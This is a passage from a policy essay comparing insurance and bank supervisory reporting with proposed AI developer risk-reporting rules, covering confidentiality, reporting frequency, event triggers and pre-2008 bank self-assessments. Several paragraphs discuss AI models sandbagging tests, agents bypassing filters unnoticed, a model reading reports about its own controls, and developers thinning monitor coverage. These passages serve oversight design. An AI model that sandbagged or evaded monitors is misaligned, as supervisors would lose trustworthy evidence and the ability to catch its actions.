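The ECB publishes the binding capital add-ons of individual banks but keeps their internal capital adequacy assessments (ICAAPs) confidential. For example, anyone can look up ABN AMRO's add-on, but not the loss estimates in its ICAAP. Investors can see the supervisor's conclusion and ask the bank to explain it, while the bank's worst scenario stays confidential. However, they cannot tell whether the supervisor read the ICAAP carefully. Publication may also give a bank another reason to argue for a low add-on.

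#### The 2026 proposals

The NAIC's recent revisions changed the Guidance Manual but left Section 8 alone. For banks, however, US rules on the secrecy of supervisory information may loosen. In August the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed letting a bank share this information without prior approval in six situations. The recipients could include sister companies, contractors, merger partners and candidates for senior jobs, and in many cases the bank would need a confidentiality agreement. The OCC (2026) wrote that its current rules give too much weight to secrecy and make it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable. It would also stop withholding most records at least 25 years old. The FDIC made a similar proposal in June, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public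 Information* (2026). Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October.

The OCC proposal also clarifies that the copy of a business plan a bank gives its examiners is supervisory information, but the copy on the bank's computers is not. A bank therefore could not withhold an ordinary business record from a litigant merely by sending it to its supervisor.

Most of these changes would help banks and their business partners. The public would gain mainly from the 25-year rule, which would expose weak supervision too late for anyone to correct it.

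### Does secrecy buy candour?

In theory, people write more frankly when fewer people can use their words against them. In 1992 a federal appeals court considered a case in which shareholders had subpoenaed examination reports on a bank holding company (Leagle). According to *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016), the court reasoned that bank managers must be open with examiners and examiners must be frank in return. In 1966 a judge in *United States v. Provident National Bank* wrote that banks "feel free to 'tell all'" to examiners under the system then in place. Secrecy may also prevent direct harm, since news of a critical report could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have fixed its problems.

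These are judges' beliefs about how bankers behave, and they are hard to test because outsiders cannot read the reports. American courts have considered a similar claim in disputes over a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect a company's own reviews of its mistakes. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a court protected the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed a patient's death, because it thought doctors would not speak honestly if their comments could reach a jury. An influential Harvard Law Review note, *The Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis* (1983), limited the privilege to information that people would stop providing if litigants could obtain it.

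Later courts were more sceptical. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for confidential reviews of professors seeking tenure. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others would support their judgements with specific examples. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reason to conduct them to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

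Some better evidence comes from central banking. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares how members spoke before and after the change. Less experienced members prepared better but also conformed more, and the benefit of preparation appeared to be larger. The setting differs from a company's risk report, since committee members did not fear that a plaintiff would quote them in court. Still, the study supports the Supreme Court's guess that readers can improve a document as well as make its author cautious.

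The insurance record also suggests that confidentiality alone does not ensure complete reports. Despite Section 8, one regulator in the NAIC's 2025 survey complained that insurers had removed significant information from theirs. Confidentiality does not remove incentives created by the supervisor, such as the prospect of a closer examination or, for the German banks in Behn and colleagues' study, a higher capital requirement.

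Secrecy has two clear drawbacks to weigh against this uncertain benefit. If a commissioner files Pellworth's report without reading it, policyholders and journalists cannot find out by comparing the report with what the commissioner did. Ruiz also loses what may be the best evidence of what Pellworth knew. Insurers can answer that Pellworth might never have written the damaging estimate if Ruiz could obtain it. This argument is weaker when the law requires the assessment, because Pellworth cannot avoid the risk by writing nothing. It still has some force, because Pellworth can choose vague words.

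An override for good cause seems a fairer compromise than an absolute bar, because a court can protect most reports while releasing one that a victim needs. However, a company must write the report without knowing whether a judge will release it.

### What SB 53 protects, and from whom

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internal models. Amendments replaced this requirement with one for confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the final text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summaries from unauthorized access. The summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act.

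Suppose one of Fennick's internal models broke into a hospital's network, the hospital lost its patient records, and Ruiz's lawyer now represents the hospital. A public-records request for Fennick's summary would fail, as one did against Pellworth. But SB 53 has none of Section 8's other defences.

| Protection | NAIC Act | US bank supervision | SB 53 internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public-records requests** | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
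| **Demands for the regulator's copy in a private suit** | Barred | Examiners' opinions protected unless there is good cause; facts are not | No specific rule |
| **Use as evidence in a private suit** | Barred | Depends on the court's ruling on privilege | No specific rule |
| **Testimony by officials in a private suit** | Barred | Usually needs the agency's authorisation | No specific rule |
| **Existing privilege in documents the firm hands over** | Preserved | Preserved by statute | No specific rule |

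Fennick could still rely on general law. California lets public bodies resist disclosing some information that officials received in confidence, and a judge can order a litigant to keep trade secrets private. But the company could not be sure that these protections would apply. Its lawyers would probably advise it to write a short summary and leave out legal advice, which could lose its privilege once the state received it. SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be, so Fennick could follow that advice without obviously breaking the law.

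The state can also make less use of the summaries than of other reports. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this permission does not cover internal-use summaries. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but it need not do so for the summaries. California has therefore given developers firm protection from public disclosure but much less certain protection from litigants, the readers a frank author has most reason to fear.

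### Competitors, attackers, litigants and the public

These readers could use a risk report in different ways, so a single rule will protect some information too much and some too little.

Competitors want to know how a developer trains its models and speeds up its research. Redaction can remove these methods from a report and leave the conclusion about risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

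Redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it could not veto reports by METR staff working inside the company but could require narrow redactions. The next month METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic had withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, since rivals could copy methods that speed up research. But readers must take METR's judgement largely on trust, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the same redactions. OpenAI's terms for its own outside assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), also let it redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

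A supervisor with the full text could judge whether each redaction was necessary. Delaney and colleagues accept redactions in public summaries, but think a regulator with the proper authority should generally receive material safety information even if it is confidential. They also want developers to explain why they left out any expected category of evidence. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the developer deliberately omitted a result or never ran the test.

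Confidentiality agreements do not deter attackers. Delaney and colleagues propose their confidential annex because a list of who can access a model's files, how the company monitors them and how it vets staff could help a malicious employee steal the model. They also propose that developers consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read a report about the controls on it. Fennick should therefore keep its security annex out of any folder that its coding model can search.

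Bank supervisors have begun to reduce the number of copies of banks' highly sensitive records. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) covers material such as network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. Examiners may read this material at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version, instead of storing it themselves. A Federal Reserve (2026) announcement adds that the agencies must still have access to it throughout an examination. An AI supervisor could inspect Fennick's most sensitive security records in the same way.

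The agencies also promised to notify banks within 72 hours of a serious breach of supervisory information. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that banks cannot enforce this promise, although a binding rule requires them to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours. An AI law should make notification a binding duty for the supervisor, since a developer may need to change its defences immediately after a leak.

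The best model for limiting litigants' access is probably the bank examination privilege, with a firmer legal basis. The law could protect a developer's written judgements about risk unless a victim showed good cause, while leaving test results, activity logs and other factual records open to discovery. It should also preserve attorney-client privilege when a developer gives documents to the supervisor. A state could not guarantee this protection in suits under federal law, but Congress could, as it did for the reports that banks file on suspicious transactions, which courts protect in both federal and state cases.

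The public needs to know a report's conclusion and whether anyone acted on it. The ECB's published add-ons suggest a way to disclose both. If a supervisor restricted Fennick's model to vetted customers because of poor testing, it could announce the restriction and the general reason while keeping the test methods secret. It could also release older reports after a fixed delay. The 25 years that bank regulators propose would be far too long for AI, because developers replace their models quickly. After two or three years, much of a report might be of little use to competitors but still let researchers compare the developer's predictions with what happened. The security annex would have to stay confidential for as long as the company used the same defences.

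## How often to assess and report: annual cycles and event triggers

Pellworth Insurance, the fictional American insurer, files its ORSA Summary Report on 1 June. In July its directors decide to double the number of houses it covers along one coast. Section 4 of the NAIC Act requires Pellworth to conduct a new ORSA because its risks have changed significantly. But Section 5 does not require it to file a summary more than once a year, so the commissioner may not see the new findings until the following June, eleven months after the decision and after the hurricane season has ended.

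The commissioner could legally find out sooner, since Section 7 lets the commissioner request the supporting documents at any time. But the Act does not require Pellworth to tell anyone that it has begun a new assessment, and a commissioner who has not heard of one has no reason to ask. The Act also leaves "significant" undefined, so Pellworth is the first to judge whether a change counts as significant.

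State laws contain this gap too. The Washington State Legislature's *Must conduct an ORSA at least annually* (2015) includes the duty to reassess after a significant change, and its *Submission of ORSA summary reports* includes the yearly limit on filing. The California Insurance Code has the same limit, although California's default for AI developers' internal-use summaries is every three months.

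### Which changes lead to a new report

Other regimes also separate the duty to reassess from the duty to report, and few of them connect the two firmly.

| Rules | What calls for a new assessment | When the supervisor learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| **NAIC Act** | A significant change in risks | With the next yearly summary, unless the commissioner asks for documents |
| **ICP 16** | A significant change, in guidance only | Each country decides |
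| **EU insurers** | Any significant change | Within two weeks of finishing |
| **British insurers** | Any significant change | Within 10 business days of finishing |
| **Swiss insurers** | A significant change may lead to a full or partial repeat | By 31 January, unless FINMA orders a report sooner |
| **Australian insurers** | No event trigger, but the insurer tells APRA about changes in its capital adequacy | With the next annual report |
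| **Bermudian insurers** | The yearly filing date | With the next capital return |
| **British banks** | A change suggesting that the bank needs more capital | When the supervisor asks for the updated ICAAP |

Only the EU and British insurance rules guarantee the supervisor a new report after a change. But a good annual assessment makes some triggers unnecessary. The PRA expects British insurers to consider both their current risks and how those risks are likely to change under their proposed strategy. If Saltmarsh Mutual knows in January that it will buy a rival in March, its January report should cover the purchase. Triggers are needed mainly for events that the company did not plan or whose effects it could not predict.

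### Why insurers report once a year

An annual cycle suits the way insurers already work. A drafting note in the NAIC Act lets the filing date vary with each insurer's strategic planning, so that the commissioner receives the most current information. UnitedHealth Group, in a July 2026 letter among the NAIC meeting papers, defended this flexibility because it matches insurers' annual risk assessments and business plans. An ORSA written in the middle of a planning cycle would have to rely on last year's plan or an unfinished new one.

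Boards and accounts also follow an annual calendar, which matters to insurers when regulators set filing dates. US regulators have been considering a single national date, early enough for them to read the report before their October analysis of insurance groups. One respondent to the survey in NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026) opposed 1 July and asked for 1 December. It argued that a July deadline would come before directors had reviewed the results and the stress tests. The later date would give directors more time, but if the figures date from 31 December, the regulator would receive them when they were eleven months old instead of six.

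Regulators can tolerate this delay because they have other sources. US insurers file financial statements every quarter, and those for the second quarter are normally due by 15 August, about six weeks after the quarter ends, according to Forvis Mazars' *August 2026 NAIC Related Activity* (2026). Regulators from different states also discuss particular companies with each other. NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that a group of financial analysts met privately five times between late April and mid-August to do this. A commissioner who is worried by the quarterly figures or by one of these meetings can ask the insurer for more information.

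### When risks move faster than the calendar

The rise in interest rates in 2022 shows how quickly an annual report can go out of date. The Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero until March of that year and had raised it above 4% by December. Suppose Pellworth had filed in January 2022, with a stress test in which rates rose by one percentage point. If it owned $5 billion of bonds that lost about 4% of their value for each one-point rise, the test would have shown a loss of $200 million. If the rates on those bonds had then risen by three points, the loss would have been about $600 million before the next report was due.

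Quarterly statements might not reveal this. US insurers' regulatory accounts generally carry high-quality bonds at cost, with small adjustments over time, because insurers usually hold them to maturity. Pellworth's loss would appear only if the company had to sell the bonds, perhaps to pay claims after a hurricane. The commissioner would need to ask how much Pellworth would lose in a forced sale. The NAIC manual allows for this by listing the economic environment among the reasons to request more information.

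The recent large increase in US life insurers' use of reinsurance shows what supervisors ask for when a risk grows across many companies. A reinsurer may fail to pay, or the insurer may have to take back policies it had passed on. According to the NAIC minutes, regulators generally believe this needs immediate attention. Their concern came from special reports on whether insurers had reserved enough for certain reinsured policies, and from information that several states had shared about their own worries.

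In August 2026 the committee asked the group responsible for the life insurers' capital formula to look at these risks. It also asked for comments on whether to amend a separate model law on the disclosure of material transactions. Regulators can see an insurer's new reinsurance agreements with its sister companies but not those with unrelated reinsurers. None of these measures would make the ORSA more frequent. The committee sought information about the transactions that were creating the risk, which is a better use of time than a second general report each year.

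### How much AI models change between reports

METR (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, time horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

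| Time between reports | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| One year | 10 times | 272 hours |

With annual reports, the models a supervisor reads about would go from handling three or four days of skilled work in one report to nearly seven weeks in the next. An insurer growing at the same rate would go from covering 10,000 houses to about 100,000.

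Risk may not grow as fast as these numbers. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can work ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. Risk might hardly change for months, then rise sharply once models can carry out a whole cyberattack without help. But the calculation does show that by the time one annual AI report replaced another, the evidence in the old report would describe a very different generation of models from the current one.

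Shortening the cycle helps less than the table suggests, because a developer's models improve in steps. If Fennick, the fictional developer, releases a new model every six months, its models' abilities might stay level for most of that time and then triple in a day. A quarterly report sent the day before a release would be out of date almost immediately.

Fixed reporting dates can miss the period when a developer is using a model only internally. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A developer with a quarterly report due on 31 March could have told the state about such a model a week before the announcement. If its reports were due on 15 February and 15 May, the first report to cover the model would have come after the announcement. The internal period lasted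 42 days, so a randomly timed quarterly deadline had a 46% chance of falling within it, and an annual deadline had a 12% chance.

### Four candidate triggers

A trigger has to be clear enough for the company and its regulator to know when it has occurred. It should also be hard to avoid, and rare enough that reporting does not take up too much staff time.

#### The start of extensive internal use

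The strongest candidate for an event trigger is the moment when staff begin to rely on a new model, because it comes before most of the harm the model could do inside the company. The date is also easy to establish from access records. But the word "extensive" is open to interpretation, so Fennick could give the model to 40 engineers and call it a pilot for two months. A limit on the number of users would not solve this, because one engineer can run thousands of copies. A better rule would apply as soon as the model could change the company's main code, its security controls or the training of other models, however many people used it.

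Developers also create many short-lived variants, and it would be unreasonable to require a report on each. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the argument also covers the rest. An initial check seems manageable. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview internally, including tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A one-day review could support a short notice to the supervisor, but it cannot replace a full risk report.

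#### A capability threshold

The supervisor might require a new report when a model reaches a set test result, such as a time horizon above 40 hours or its first completion of a specified simulated cyberattack. Because the developer runs the tests, Fennick could avoid the trigger by postponing them, giving the model poor tools or stopping after a few attempts. A model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, would produce the same low score without any dishonesty by the staff. The rule would therefore have to specify when the tests take place and how hard the testers must try. It would also need frequent revision, since models soon reach the top score on many tests.

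Delaney and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed score or an agreed scale of danger by comparing an internal system with the developer's own public models. A system needs a report if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. But a company that has already released a dangerous model has a higher baseline and so has less to report. The supervisor could correct for this by using the safest leading developer's public model as the baseline, though comparing models across companies is harder.

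#### The removal of a safeguard

If the previous report listed a model's safeguards, removing one undermines the argument that the model was safe. The July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face began with the usual safeguards switched off, so a notice before the test would have been useful. Engineers normally change such settings deliberately, so the date of the change is easy to find.

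A developer can avoid this trigger by weakening a safeguard instead of removing it. Fennick might cut the share of its agents' actions that a monitor checks from 100% to 10% and truthfully say that the monitor is still running. The first report should therefore state such figures, and a large fall in any of them should count as a removal. The trigger can also cause false alarms, because safety researchers routinely use versions of a model without the normal refusals to find out what it can do. Requiring a report each time would discourage useful tests. The supervisor could approve a standard setup for isolated experiments and require notice only when a test departs from it.

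#### A serious incident

An incident provides evidence that no forecast can, but only after something has gone wrong. Also, a developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents, and therefore write fewer reports, than a careful one.

Existing laws require incident reports, but a report of what happened is not a new risk assessment. Delaney and colleagues would require a new safety argument after an incident that was both significant and unforeseen. Suppose Fennick had predicted that its agents would occasionally try to bypass a filter and that its monitor would catch them. If the monitor catches one, the incident supports the earlier argument. If an agent bypasses the filter and nobody notices for a week, Fennick should have to explain why its assessment was wrong. This would usually take little extra work, because a sensible company would investigate anyway.

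### Would constant reporting produce boilerplate?

More frequent reporting could make risk reports worse. RIMS (2016), the professional society for risk managers, observed that a company's main risks usually change little from one period to the next, so managers and directors may come to see regular risk reports as routine. US insurers already complain that their ORSA reports keep growing, and quarterly reporting could quadruple the amount of text they repeat.

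The objection is strong for insurers and somewhat weaker for AI developers, because a supervisor has reason to question a report that is nearly identical to the last one when the developer's models have improved substantially. Still, staff who have to write about governance every three months will reuse old paragraphs even when the models have changed.

The best remedy is to have companies report changes and figures between full reports, with little new prose. The NAIC manual already calls for a short summary of material changes since the previous year, with the reasons for them. Some insurers also send a copy with every edit marked, and analysts in the NAIC survey said these copies made their reviews more efficient. ACLI warned in the NAIC papers that marked copies could draw attention to trivial edits and away from important risks. Both points are plausible, so a regulator should ask for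 the marked copy only as a supplement to the company's own account of what matters.

For routine AI updates, Delaney and colleagues would let a developer reaffirm its earlier argument and update figures such as the number of people with access, security incidents and usage. The developer could also refer to recent expensive tests without repeating them. But Delaney and colleagues point out that arguments based on a model's lack of ability are the most likely to weaken as models improve. If Fennick's case depends on its model being unable to plan a long cyberattack, it should not be able to reaffirm that case for a more capable model without new tests. An argument that depends on access controls can last longer, provided that testers keep trying to break those controls.

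### A schedule with several layers

Delaney and colleagues combine event triggers with regular reports. A developer would send a full update within 14 days if a change seriously undermined its safety argument, or a shorter one on the affected points if the change undermined only part of it. It would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one. A short notice ahead of the full update would make this more useful to a supervisor, because 14 days is a long time for a dangerous model to run without the supervisor knowing. So would a yearly review of matters that change slowly.

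| Layer | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Before extensive internal use or the planned removal of a safeguard; as soon as possible after an unexpected event | The model, the change, and which systems it can affect |
| **Event report** | 14 days after the trigger | A full or partial safety argument, depending on the size of the change |
| **Quarterly update** | Every three months | Key figures, minor changes and any argument that needs new evidence |
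| **Annual review** | Once a year | Governance, the board's conclusions, and a comparison of past predictions with results |

Under this schedule, Fennick would send a notice by 1 February, when its staff began using the new model, and a full report by 15 February, two months before the public release. For Mythos Preview, the full report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The 14 days should run from the event, whereas the British deadline for insurers runs from the end of the assessment.

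The cost would be modest for companies of this size. If Fennick had four triggers in a year, it would send four notices, four event reports, four quarterly updates and one annual review. Five such developers would send the supervisor 65 documents a year, most of them short. The larger expense would be the staff needed to read them quickly, since a notice left unread for a month is no more useful than a late report.

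Insurance regulators could adopt the first layer. Under the NAIC manual, insurers already tell the commissioner when they expect to file. If they also had to send a short notice whenever they began an extra ORSA, Pellworth's commissioner would learn of the coastal expansion in July and could use existing powers to ask for the results. The Act would not need to require a second summary report.

A developer might still fail to recognise a trigger, or ignore one because it was inconvenient. At the annual review, the supervisor could check for this by sampling access records and changes to safeguards, then looking for the notices that should have followed. If Fennick's records showed that a model had been able to edit training code since November, but Fennick's notice arrived in February, the supervisor could pursue a specific breach without first proving that the model was dangerous.

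## What bank self-assessments did before the 2008 crisis

Frequent reports are of little use if the assessments in them are wrong. The 2008 financial crisis was the first severe test of banks' assessments of their own capital (ICAAPs), although most were new or unfinished when it began.

### What existed, and when

In *Assessing Capital Adequacy in Relation to Risk at Large Banking Organizations* (1999), the Federal Reserve told US examiners to check whether large banks measured all their material risks, related their capital to those risks, set explicit capital goals and checked whether they were meeting them. This was guidance, not regulation, and most banks only had to make steady progress towards such a process. Banks heavily involved in securitisation, which turns loans into securities for investors, needed a sound process immediately. Eight years later, securitised mortgages were the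 main source of large banks' losses.

In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013, gave each bank its own capital guidance above the international minimum. The Basel Committee agreed Pillar 2 in 2004 and the EU adopted it in 2006, but EU banks could stay on the old rules until the start of 2008. In September 2006, less than a year before credit markets seized up, the new rules were still only a proposal in the United States, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2006).

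The crisis therefore cannot show how well a mature ICAAP regime would have worked. The official reviews also mostly covered general risk management rather than ICAAP documents. They are better evidence about economic capital models and stress tests, which many large banks already used and later built into their ICAAPs.

### How the models worked

An economic capital model starts with a loss distribution, which shows how likely the bank is to lose each possible amount, usually over one year. The bank then picks a confidence level, such as 99.9%, and finds the amount its losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand. It subtracts the average loss, which it expects to cover from the interest it charges and the money it has set aside for bad loans. The remainder is its economic capital. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices and issues in economic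 capital frameworks* (2009), nearly all large international banks chose the confidence level they thought they needed to keep a particular credit rating.

The amount of economic capital depends heavily on whether losses occur together. Suppose Eastmoor, the invented bank, has 100 property loans. Each has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and each default would cost €50 million. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than seven in a year is less than one in a thousand. Seven defaults would cost €350 million and the average annual loss is €100 million, so the model gives the difference, €250 million, as economic capital.

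Now suppose a property slump happens in one year out of 20. The chance of default is 21% in a slump and 1% in any other year, so the average is still 2%. The loss at the 99.9% level rises from seven defaults to 30, and economic capital rises to €1.4 billion. An analyst with ten years of data that include no slump might never see the difference.

Banks faced the same problem when they added up different types of risk. Suppose Eastmoor needs €3 billion for all its loans and €4 billion for its investments. Like the insurer in the NAIC's worked example, it deducts an amount for diversification and holds less than €7 billion. More than 60% of banks in a 2007 survey cited by the Basel Committee combined risks using estimated correlations. With this method, Eastmoor's total in billions of euros would be √(3² + 4² + 2 × *ρ* × 3 × 4), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two risks.

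| Correlation | Capital needed | Saving from diversification |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | €5.0 billion | 29% |
| 0.25 | €5.6 billion | 20% |
| 0.8 | €6.6 billion | 5% |
| 1 | €7.0 billion | 0% |

If Eastmoor assumes a correlation of 0.25 and the true figure in a crisis is 0.8, it will be about €1.1 billion short, even if both of its separate estimates are right.

In the same survey, banks put their savings from diversification at 10 to 30%. Many had too little data to estimate the correlations and relied on staff judgement or consultants' figures. Some deliberately rounded their estimates up. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reported that many supervisors doubted the savings and did not accept them for supervisory purposes. It also warned that two risks together can be worse than their sum. For example, if a bank lends in a foreign currency, a fall in the borrower's own currency can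 cause a default, a danger that separate models of currency and credit risk may miss.

The Basel Committee began this study before the crisis and did not assess how the models performed in it. The best source on that is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The group's members, officials who oversaw the largest international banks, interviewed managers at eleven banks and securities firms in November 2007. Firms that did badly had often kept using correlations from better times. Most firms also measured trading risk by value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only a small share of days. At the usual 99% level, they should have exceeded it less than once a quarter, but firms reported exceeding it between two and sixteen times in the third quarter of 2007.

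### Liquidity, the risk outside the models

A bank can have ample capital and still run out of cash, because it funds loans that last decades with money borrowed for days or months. Banks typically held no economic capital against this liquidity risk and relied instead on internal controls and emergency funding plans. This was defensible, since capital tied up in mortgages can't be used to repay depositors immediately. But it meant that a bank's safety could depend on a plan that its main risk model did not cover.

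The plans failed in similar ways. Many of the eleven firms had assumed that the worst event would affect only them, and that they could always borrow against good securities. They had not expected to take on more assets during a crisis, but some rescued investment vehicles they had no legal duty to support, because abandoning them would have damaged the firms' reputations. All eleven still found enough cash to operate through the end of 2007, though at a higher cost.

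Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had only 77 branches but £113.5 billion in assets by June 2007, according to a European Commission document on its rescue. More than two-thirds of its growth in 2006 came from selling mortgage-backed securities and covered bonds, and only about 12% from retail deposits. When investors stopped buying in August 2007, it could not replace the money. News of emergency support from the Bank of England set off the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The Treasury eventually guaranteed up to £51 billion of its liabilities, and the government nationalised it in February 2008 (National Audit Office, 2009).

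Northern Rock's capital calculation looked reassuring until a few weeks before the run. On 29 June the FSA approved its use of the new Basel rules, including Pillar 2. In July the bank said those rules allowed it to raise its interim dividend by 30%, according to company results quoted in a blog post, *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007). The run began on 14 September, eleven weeks after the approval.

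Liquidity had also been a minor part of the 1999 American guidance. The introduction mentioned it, but the four headings for the risks to assess were credit, market, interest rate, and operational and other risks.

### Stress tests based on good years

A stress test should reveal risks that a bank's ordinary model misses. The Senior Supervisors Group found that several of the firms that lost money had based their stress tests and their ordinary models on the same price history, so the tests revealed nothing new.

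The largest losses came from "super-senior" securities, whose holders lose money only after all the other investors in a pool of mortgage debt have lost theirs. These securities were too new to have much price history. Because rating agencies had given them the top grade, Aaa, some firms substituted the history of Aaa corporate bonds, which had been very stable. But mortgages in a pool are more likely to fail together than companies are, because a national fall in house prices hurts nearly all of them. These firms' tests therefore greatly understated the risk.

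Some risk managers proposed harsher scenarios but found that the larger the shock, the less plausible it seemed to senior managers and the heads of trading businesses. Accepting a severe scenario could also mean paying for protection or giving up profitable business.

Even a good stress test often had no direct effect on a bank's capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that banks more commonly used the results to confirm their economic capital figures or to plan what managers would do in an emergency. Those plans might include selling assets or raising new capital, but banks did not seem to consider what could prevent this. For example, many banks might try to sell the same assets at once, as in the case of Bermuda's life insurers.

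The supervisors accepted that no test can predict the size of every shock. But some of the eleven firms anticipated trouble in mid-2006 and cut their exposure while that was still cheap. Others bought more mortgage securities until the summer of 2007, despite clear signs of stress in the market. These firms could have known that their exposure was growing in a weakening market, even though the full crisis was hard to predict.

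### Results that managers did not use

In some of the firms that did badly, useful information never reached the people who could act on it. One department would notice that lending standards were slipping while another kept buying the resulting loans. Layers of management delayed or distorted warnings on their way up. Firms that did well discussed risks across departments and charged each business for the emergency cash it might need, which gave traders a reason to take that need into account.

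Senior managers at most banks seem to have formally supported economic capital. In a 2005 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey cited by the Basel Committee, only 14% of respondents blamed a lack of senior management support for difficulties in introducing it, but 64% said it was hard to integrate into management decisions. Banks also rarely used it to set pay, although managers cared most about pay. Traders whose bonuses depended on the current year's profit had little reason to worry about losses that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring.

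#### Twenty firms grade themselves

In November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed, supervisors asked 20 large financial firms to compare their risk management with 188 published recommendations and observations. The firms presented the results to their boards and supervisors in early 2009. The exercise was not an ICAAP, but it is unusually direct evidence of how firms judge themselves. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) includes these scores:

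| Subject | Firms "fully aligned" | Firms "partially aligned" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Governance policies | 20 | 0 |
| Liquidity monitoring and planning | 18 | 2 |
| Range of stress scenarios | 7 | 13 |
| Concentration of risk | 7 | 13 |

Supervisors found the assessments too positive overall, partly because firms gave themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned or begun. Firms claimed that their directors had enough technical expertise but offered little evidence. They rated themselves highest on governance, where a firm can quickly change a committee's charter or a reporting line. Supervisors thought many of the other improvements would need better computer systems, which take years and cost far more.

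The supervisors did not independently verify the submissions, so their judgement could also be wrong. But they thought the firms had ranked their practices in broadly the right order, and agreed that stress testing and risk measurement were among the weakest. A self-assessment can therefore help a supervisor decide where to look first, even if its grades are too high.

### Supervisors who accepted the answer

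About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel extended the gap between the bank's major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Six months before the run, the bank breached its capital rules without telling shareholders, Property Week reported, citing The Times. The FSA continued to supervise the bank lightly.

The FSA then had its internal auditors investigate. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) describes the four main failings they found. Supervisors had not pressed managers hard enough about the weakness of Northern Rock's business model as markets changed. Senior FSA staff had not checked the quality of that supervision, too few people had worked on the bank, and they had not made full use of the information the FSA already held. The last failing matters most for self-assessment, because a longer report from the bank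 would not have fixed it.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* was harsher. It first blamed Northern Rock's directors for a "reckless business model" that relied too much on wholesale funding, which comes from financial markets instead of ordinary depositors. It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, told the committee that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict, but admitted a gap in the FSA's stress tests, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. His defence applies to the timing of the crisis, but not to the bank's dependence on wholesale funding, which was visible in its accounts.

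The larger failure of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the government rescued in October 2008, led to similar criticism. In its report on RBS, the Financial Services Authority blamed errors by the bank's managers and weaknesses in the global rules. It also admitted that flaws in its own approach had led to "insufficient challenge".

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme that let five large investment banks calculate their capital with their own models if they accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. One of them, Bear Stearns, ran out of cash in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. In September, the SEC's inspector general reported that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff had known about its high debts and concentration in mortgages but had not made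 it reduce them. The SEC closed the programme the same month.

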